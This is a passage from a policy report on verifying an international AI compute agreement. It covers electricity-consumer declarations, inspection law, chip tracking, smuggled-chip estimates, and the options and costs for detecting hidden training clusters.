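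A federal judge in Texas delayed the deadline, and on 1 March the government settled, agreeing to drop the survey and destroy the answers it already had. So no court decided whether the government may demand such information. The miners' most effective arguments were about the rushed procedure and the planned publication, and a government preparing for a treaty could avoid both.

The EIA has moved more slowly since. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). The same month, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged the agency to require yearly reports from data centres "and other large energy consumers", which would include smelters (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory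 Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, replied that he planned a mandatory survey, this time with public notice and comment.

On 27 November the EIA proposed the data-centre form described above. It would apply to every American data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and the agency would publish only totals. Comments close on 26 January 2027. Voltgrid News points out that the notice does not say whether companies must answer.

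This survey could not serve as a treaty declaration. It leaves out smelters, and the law protecting the answers lets the agency use them only for statistics, so officials could not pass a site's answers to inspectors. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) asks Congress to require reports that separate electricity used for training from electricity used to run finished models. These reports would give the parties to an AI agreement more information, but they too would cover only data centres.

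A register kept by utilities might come closer. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, says that US federal energy regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more. If that includes every kind of customer, the United States would have something like a use-neutral list without owners having to fill in any forms.

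### A list of wartime targets

A country's enemies could also use a list of its largest electricity consumers. A military planner would want to know which substation supplies the most steelmaking or chip production, and which plants have their own generators.

Much of what a declaration would reveal is already public. Smelter owners usually advertise their capacity, and anyone can consult satellite images, Epoch AI's database of data centres or Beijing's list of large energy users. A military can also find targets without a declaration, as Russia has done in attacking Ukrainian power stations and substations since 2022.

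The secrecy objection is stronger at a low threshold. The locations of 500 MW smelters are well known, but a 10 MW threshold would also cover thousands of ordinary-looking factories, a few of which might make missile parts. The floor plan and electrical load of each building would also be new information to an enemy.

India and Pakistan already exchange lists that are more sensitive than a list of large electricity consumers. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged the facilities' coordinates, even in years when they fought. Their lists are short and come with a promise not to attack. An AI agreement could include the same promise, at least for sites that are not military.

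States could also keep the most sensitive details at home. The verifying body would receive each site's location, capacity, stated use, and monthly electricity and output, along with a hash of the full entry, which is a short code computed from it. The hash does not reveal the entry's contents, but changing a single character produces a different hash. When the draw selects a site, the state would hand over the full entry and inspectors would check it against the hash, so the state could not change the site plan undetected after learning that inspectors were coming.

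This would weaken the remote checks, because an analyst who noticed a new cooling tower could not look up what the building beside it was supposed to contain. The agreement could let the verifying body open a fixed share of the files each year, say 5 per cent, without visiting the sites.

A more cautious government might want to withhold the locations as well. Inspectors could still select sites by code number, but foreign governments could no longer notice that a particular plant was missing from the list. The rule would then lose much of its value, so governments should give the locations to the verifying body, even if that body keeps them confidential.

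### Military sites and the right to refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not exempt military bases from challenge inspections, although the host may manage access there.

In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires companies to file declarations and admit OPCW inspectors, but officials must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant from a judge. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's final rules, the Commerce Department obtains the warrants. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection can be fined or prosecuted.

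An AI agreement would face the same constitutional limits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business turns them away. They can get one without suspecting that particular business if they chose it under a neutral general plan. A random draw should pass this test. A draw with secret weights, some based on foreign intelligence, is harder to defend, and a judge might have to examine the weights in private.

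The agreement should also allow time for a government to get a warrant from a court when an owner refuses inspectors entry. If every refusal were an immediate violation, an American smelter owner who insisted on a warrant would put the United States in breach. Drafters could count a refusal as a violation only if the government failed to overcome it within, say, 48 hours. Inspectors could watch the gates during that time.

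The Act's national-security exception is a more serious problem. It lets the President deny an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention has no such exception, so a president who used this power could put the country in breach. No president is publicly known to have used it, but other governments could reasonably ask for the same exception in an AI agreement, which would let them keep inspectors out of any site they chose.

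Some military secrets are harder to protect than a chemical recipe. The El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California draws about 30 MW and simulates nuclear weapons, but its chips can also train AI models. Inspectors could confirm that it exists, but covering the equipment would hide what they came to check, and letting them read its activity logs might reveal weapons research.

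One answer is to let each state keep a few named sites closed to inspectors if it declares their capacity and accepts sealed meters on the incoming power lines. The meters would show whether a site had expanded, but not what its computers were doing. With Blackwell racks, 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, a 30 MW site could reach 10^27 FLOP in about eight months. A state could therefore use any exempt site of that size to break even a generous cap. The United States and China might both accept this arrangement, since each has computers used for weapons work to protect. Countries without such computers would have reason to see it as a privilege for powerful states.

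### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI but are not close to agreeing on inspections. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term the two sides now use for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The official fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

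Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". An international body with the right to enter American steel mills would be an obvious example of what he opposes.

On 19 November the leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work.

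As of early December, neither government appears to have published any terms for verifying these understandings. The military one would be very hard to verify in any case, because inspectors cannot tell from a site visit whether a human will take part in a future decision. They could much more easily check whether a smelter contains servers. Limits on training would give the two governments a reason to check, but nobody has reported that they are discussing such limits.

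The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they wanted to start checking each other's AI computing, they could exchange lists of large sites directly, as India and Pakistan do, and use the new channel to ask about sites that seemed to be missing. This would need no international inspectorate, so it might avoid Kratsios's objection, but each side could check the other's list only against its own intelligence.

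## Whether tracking AI chips would make the declarations unnecessary

Governments could avoid most of these costs and disputes if they knew where all the AI chips were. A smelter cannot train a model without chips, so inspectors who had located every chip would not need to check smelters. This argument is convincing for chips not yet made, but much less so for the millions already sold.

### The case for following the chips

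Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that are needed to make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Watching these companies is much less work than keeping a list of 15,000 large electricity consumers.

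Chips are also closer than electricity use to what an agreement would regulate. Inspectors who visit a data centre or a smelter ultimately need to find out whether it has AI chips and what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might be easier to monitor the chips from the start.

Scher and Thiergart also argue that power use will not reveal a violator who spreads a training run over many sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and a government can get that much electricity from sources no utility would report. The US Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more. They think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for a distributed run, though not easily.

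Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building. Governments would normally refuse any transfer outside the system, and would halt production at any factory whose output they could not track. For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart would have states report what they hold. Inspectors would then count the chips and install cameras to check that none left.

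New chips might also help to prove where they are. A chip would send signed replies to servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far the chip could be from each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond of a server's request must be less than 100 km from that server. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in China, but not whether it is in a data centre or a nearby smelter. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake its replies from another location.

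### An owner is not an address

Most existing AI chips have a known owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies know where their chips are and could give inspectors the addresses.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough guess, and they also put the number without a known owner anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions.

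Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind these figures, records who owns the traced chips but not which country they are in. It relies mainly on sales that chipmakers report when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else.

Chips have apparently gone missing at this stage. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers with $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips. It also discusses Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

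Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and the estimate allows for 10 to 80 per cent.

This uncertainty would make even China's first declaration hard to check. Suppose the 1.12 million chips bought through official channels are all H100-equivalents. (Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips, but the total is close to the 22 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's 3 per cent implies.) Adding the smuggled chips gives China between 1.4 and 2.7 million at the end of 2025. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, an American analyst could not tell from the total whether the declaration was complete or a million short.

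The Chinese government could probably find many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to comply, since selling them is legal in China and reporters have found dozens of vendors. But these are also the chips it could most safely leave out if it wanted to cheat, because foreign sales records show them going somewhere else.

In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The group assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out the plan well. It estimates, with an 80 per cent range, that China could then hold 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing at the start without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

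Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, describes how the two governments would find AI chips. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and the governments would trace most other chips through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The blogger estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips. The governments would then move the chips they found to data centres that both sides could audit.

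The range for hidden chips may be optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling alone accounts for about 1.3 to 7 per cent of the world's stock, which is mostly above that range. Both estimates could be right if investigators found most of the smuggled chips, but no government has yet tried to find them all.

### The missing chips in megawatts

A million missing H100s would draw 1,200 MW, at 1.2 kW each. Blackwell racks would need about half as much power for the same computing. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 GW. That is about 0.7 kW per H100-equivalent, which falls between the H100 and Blackwell figures. If the 10 GW covers only the chips, the true load is nearer 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, because Epoch AI says a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

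The table shows the minimum number of sites a violator would need to keep each one at or below a power threshold. It applies the AI Futures Project's percentages to a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. The training times assume all the chips work together at 40 per cent of their 16-bit speed.

| Hidden H100s | Basis | Load | Sites with a 100 MW threshold | Sites with a 20 MW threshold | Sites with a 10 MW threshold | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
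|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | AI Futures Project, low end | 24 MW | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 years |
| 280,000 | AI Futures Project, high end | 340 MW | 4 | 17 | 34 | 15 weeks |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, central estimate of smuggling | 790 MW | 8 | 40 | 80 | 6 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten, unaccounted for | 1,200 MW | 12 | 60 | 120 | 4 weeks |

The last two rows are upper limits for a single violator, since one country would not hold every missing chip or hide every smuggled one. But the world's stock of chips is growing quickly. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

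Declaring every large electricity consumer, whatever the electricity is used for, would make the larger numbers of chips harder to hide. The power supply at a closed 500 MW smelter could run all 280,000 H100s in the second row. If the smelter were on a list, inspectors could visit it at any time, so a cautious violator might instead spread the chips across 34 sites of 10 MW each. That would require 34 buildings, 34 power connections and many more accomplices. A state could still avoid both problems by putting the chips in one unreported building with its own generators.

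The declaration rule does little about the smallest quantity of chips, because splitting 20,000 H100s among three buildings would keep each building below a 10 MW threshold. With Blackwell racks, two buildings would be enough.

A small hidden cluster matters more under some agreements than others. In Plan A, the permitted projects keep improving their AI under supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The plan is therefore to finish the most important work before then. A small hidden cluster is a much more urgent problem under MIRI's draft agreement, because 20,000 H100s could exceed its cap of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half.

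### When a list of power users would help most

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments can track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. A list of large electricity consumers would be most useful in the first months, when inspectors know roughly how many chips are missing but not where they are.

If sales records showed 50,000 missing chips, as in the Megaspeed case, and most were Blackwells, the chips would draw roughly 70 MW. With a list of large sites, analysts could look for a smelter whose output had fallen or a closed factory whose electricity consumption had risen by about that much. Without the list, they would first have to work out which sites could supply 70 MW.

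The first declaration should include monthly electricity use for at least the previous two years. A state that began diverting chips a year before the agreement might have converted a smelter into an AI cluster before it filed. If the declaration covered only current use, the cluster's load would look normal for the site. Utilities usually keep old bills, so including past use would add little work.

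After that, hidden chips would gradually wear out, and their owner could not easily replace them. But better training methods would make the surviving ones more useful. If training efficiency tripled each year, 20,000 hidden H100s could do after two years what 180,000 could have done at the start. They would still draw only 24 MW, so they would be no easier to find from the list of power users.

The list would become more useful again if a country began making chips in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible for leading AI chips today because the factories are too large and complex. Secret production would become easier if less advanced chips were enough for a dangerous model, but they expect that a secret factory would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

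Chip factories are large electricity consumers, so a declaration that covers all such consumers regardless of use would include them. A state could not hide a 50 MW chip factory by calling it a television factory, because it would also have to declare a television factory of that size. Inspectors looking for servers would also need to recognise chipmaking equipment, which is easy if they can enter the production areas.

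A country might instead make chips openly but refuse to let inspectors track them. It would probably stop filing its power declarations as well. Other governments could still use the last list it filed, since smelters and substations stay where they are, but they would need satellites and spies to learn what had changed.

### Three ways to combine the checks

An agreement could rely on chip tracking alone, add challenge inspections, or add both challenge inspections and use-neutral declarations. The table assumes a list of 5,000 large sites and 240 routine visits a year.

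| | Chip tracking alone | With challenge inspections | With challenge inspections and declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places inspectors may enter | Chip factories and registered data centres | Also any site under suspicion | Also 5,000 large electricity consumers |
| 280,000 old chips in a closed smelter | Found if sales records lead there | Also found if intelligence identifies the smelter | Load is likely to stand out, and inspectors can visit without an accusation |
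| 21,000 old chips in a working smelter | Found if sales records lead there | Also found if someone tips off inspectors | Also a 4.8% chance of a random visit each year |
| Old chips at many small sites | Found if sales records lead there | Also found if someone tips off inspectors | Little improvement |
| New chips missing from a factory's count | Shortage is known, but not the location | Inspectors can search a suspected site | Inspectors also have a list of large sites to search |
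| Rough yearly cost | $146 million for factory inspectors | Little more unless states use them | $24 million more |

The first cost is based on ten inspectors on duty every day at each of 20 factories, at $2,000 per inspector per day. It excludes the cost of monitoring data centres, which all three versions would need. Even if the guess is several times too high, declarations would not be the most expensive part of the system.

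Chip tracking alone places the heaviest demands on companies that make or use AI chips, and none on anyone else. It is intrusive at chip factories, which have more valuable trade secrets than smelters, but it affects few companies. Its weakness is that inspectors have the right to look for chips only where the chips are supposed to be. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing. If an agency then found a suspicious smelter, its government could raise the matter with the other side but could not insist on a visit.

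Challenge inspections would provide the right to visit a suspected site, with very little burden. One good tip and one visit could be enough to expose a closed smelter full of chips. But governments may never use these inspections, just as they have never used them under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that suspects five smelters equally would have to accuse the other side up to five times.

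Adding declarations would let inspectors visit all five without accusing anyone, and would give them some chance of finding a converted site that no foreign agency had noticed. But thousands of companies with no connection to AI would have to report to an international body, and most visits would find nothing. Small clusters would remain the main gap in all three versions.

### Declaring only idle, changed and crypto-mining sites

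Drafters could reduce the burden by listing only the sites that would be easiest to convert, such as bitcoin mines and closed smelters, and those where a recent change of owner or equipment might be the start of a conversion. Such a rule might read:

> Each party shall declare every site above the threshold load that mines cryptocurrency, whose peak load in the past twelve months was less than half its supply capacity, or whose owner, main product or electrical equipment has changed in the past three years.

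The test uses peak load because a working steel mill can average less than half its capacity while drawing nearly all of it during a melt. The three-year period would cover conversions that began before the agreement.

The list would be much shorter. If the rest of the world has twice as many crypto-mines as the United States, there are about 400 in all. If we guess that another 250 industrial sites are idle or have recently changed, the total is 650. With 240 visits a year, each site would have a 37 per cent chance of being inspected in a year and a 90 per cent chance over five years, compared with 22 per cent over five years on the full list. The yearly cost would fall from $24 million to about $11 million, most of it for the visits.

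But under the narrower rule, a state could secretly convert a working smelter and leave it off the list, which is the problem a use-neutral declaration solves. The site's peak load might not fall, and foreign governments would have to prove that something inside had changed before they could call the omission a violation. The rule would also miss a smelter that diverted 25 MW to a warehouse, unless the state admitted that it had installed new electrical equipment.

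A better compromise would be to list every large site but require very little information about most of them. The declaration for a working smelter or steel mill would give only its location, supply capacity, stated use and yearly electricity consumption. Mines and idle or recently changed sites would need the full declaration, with building plans and monthly figures. Leaving a smelter off the list would then still be a violation, whatever was inside it.

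The verifying body would also need to reserve some visits for the sites with short entries. If it set aside 40 of its 240 visits for these 4,350 sites, each would have about a 0.9 per cent chance of being inspected in a given year. The chance for each of the 650 sites with full declarations would fall from 37 to 31 per cent. A working smelter would still be a fairly safe place to hide chips from random inspections, but its owner could not rule out a visit.
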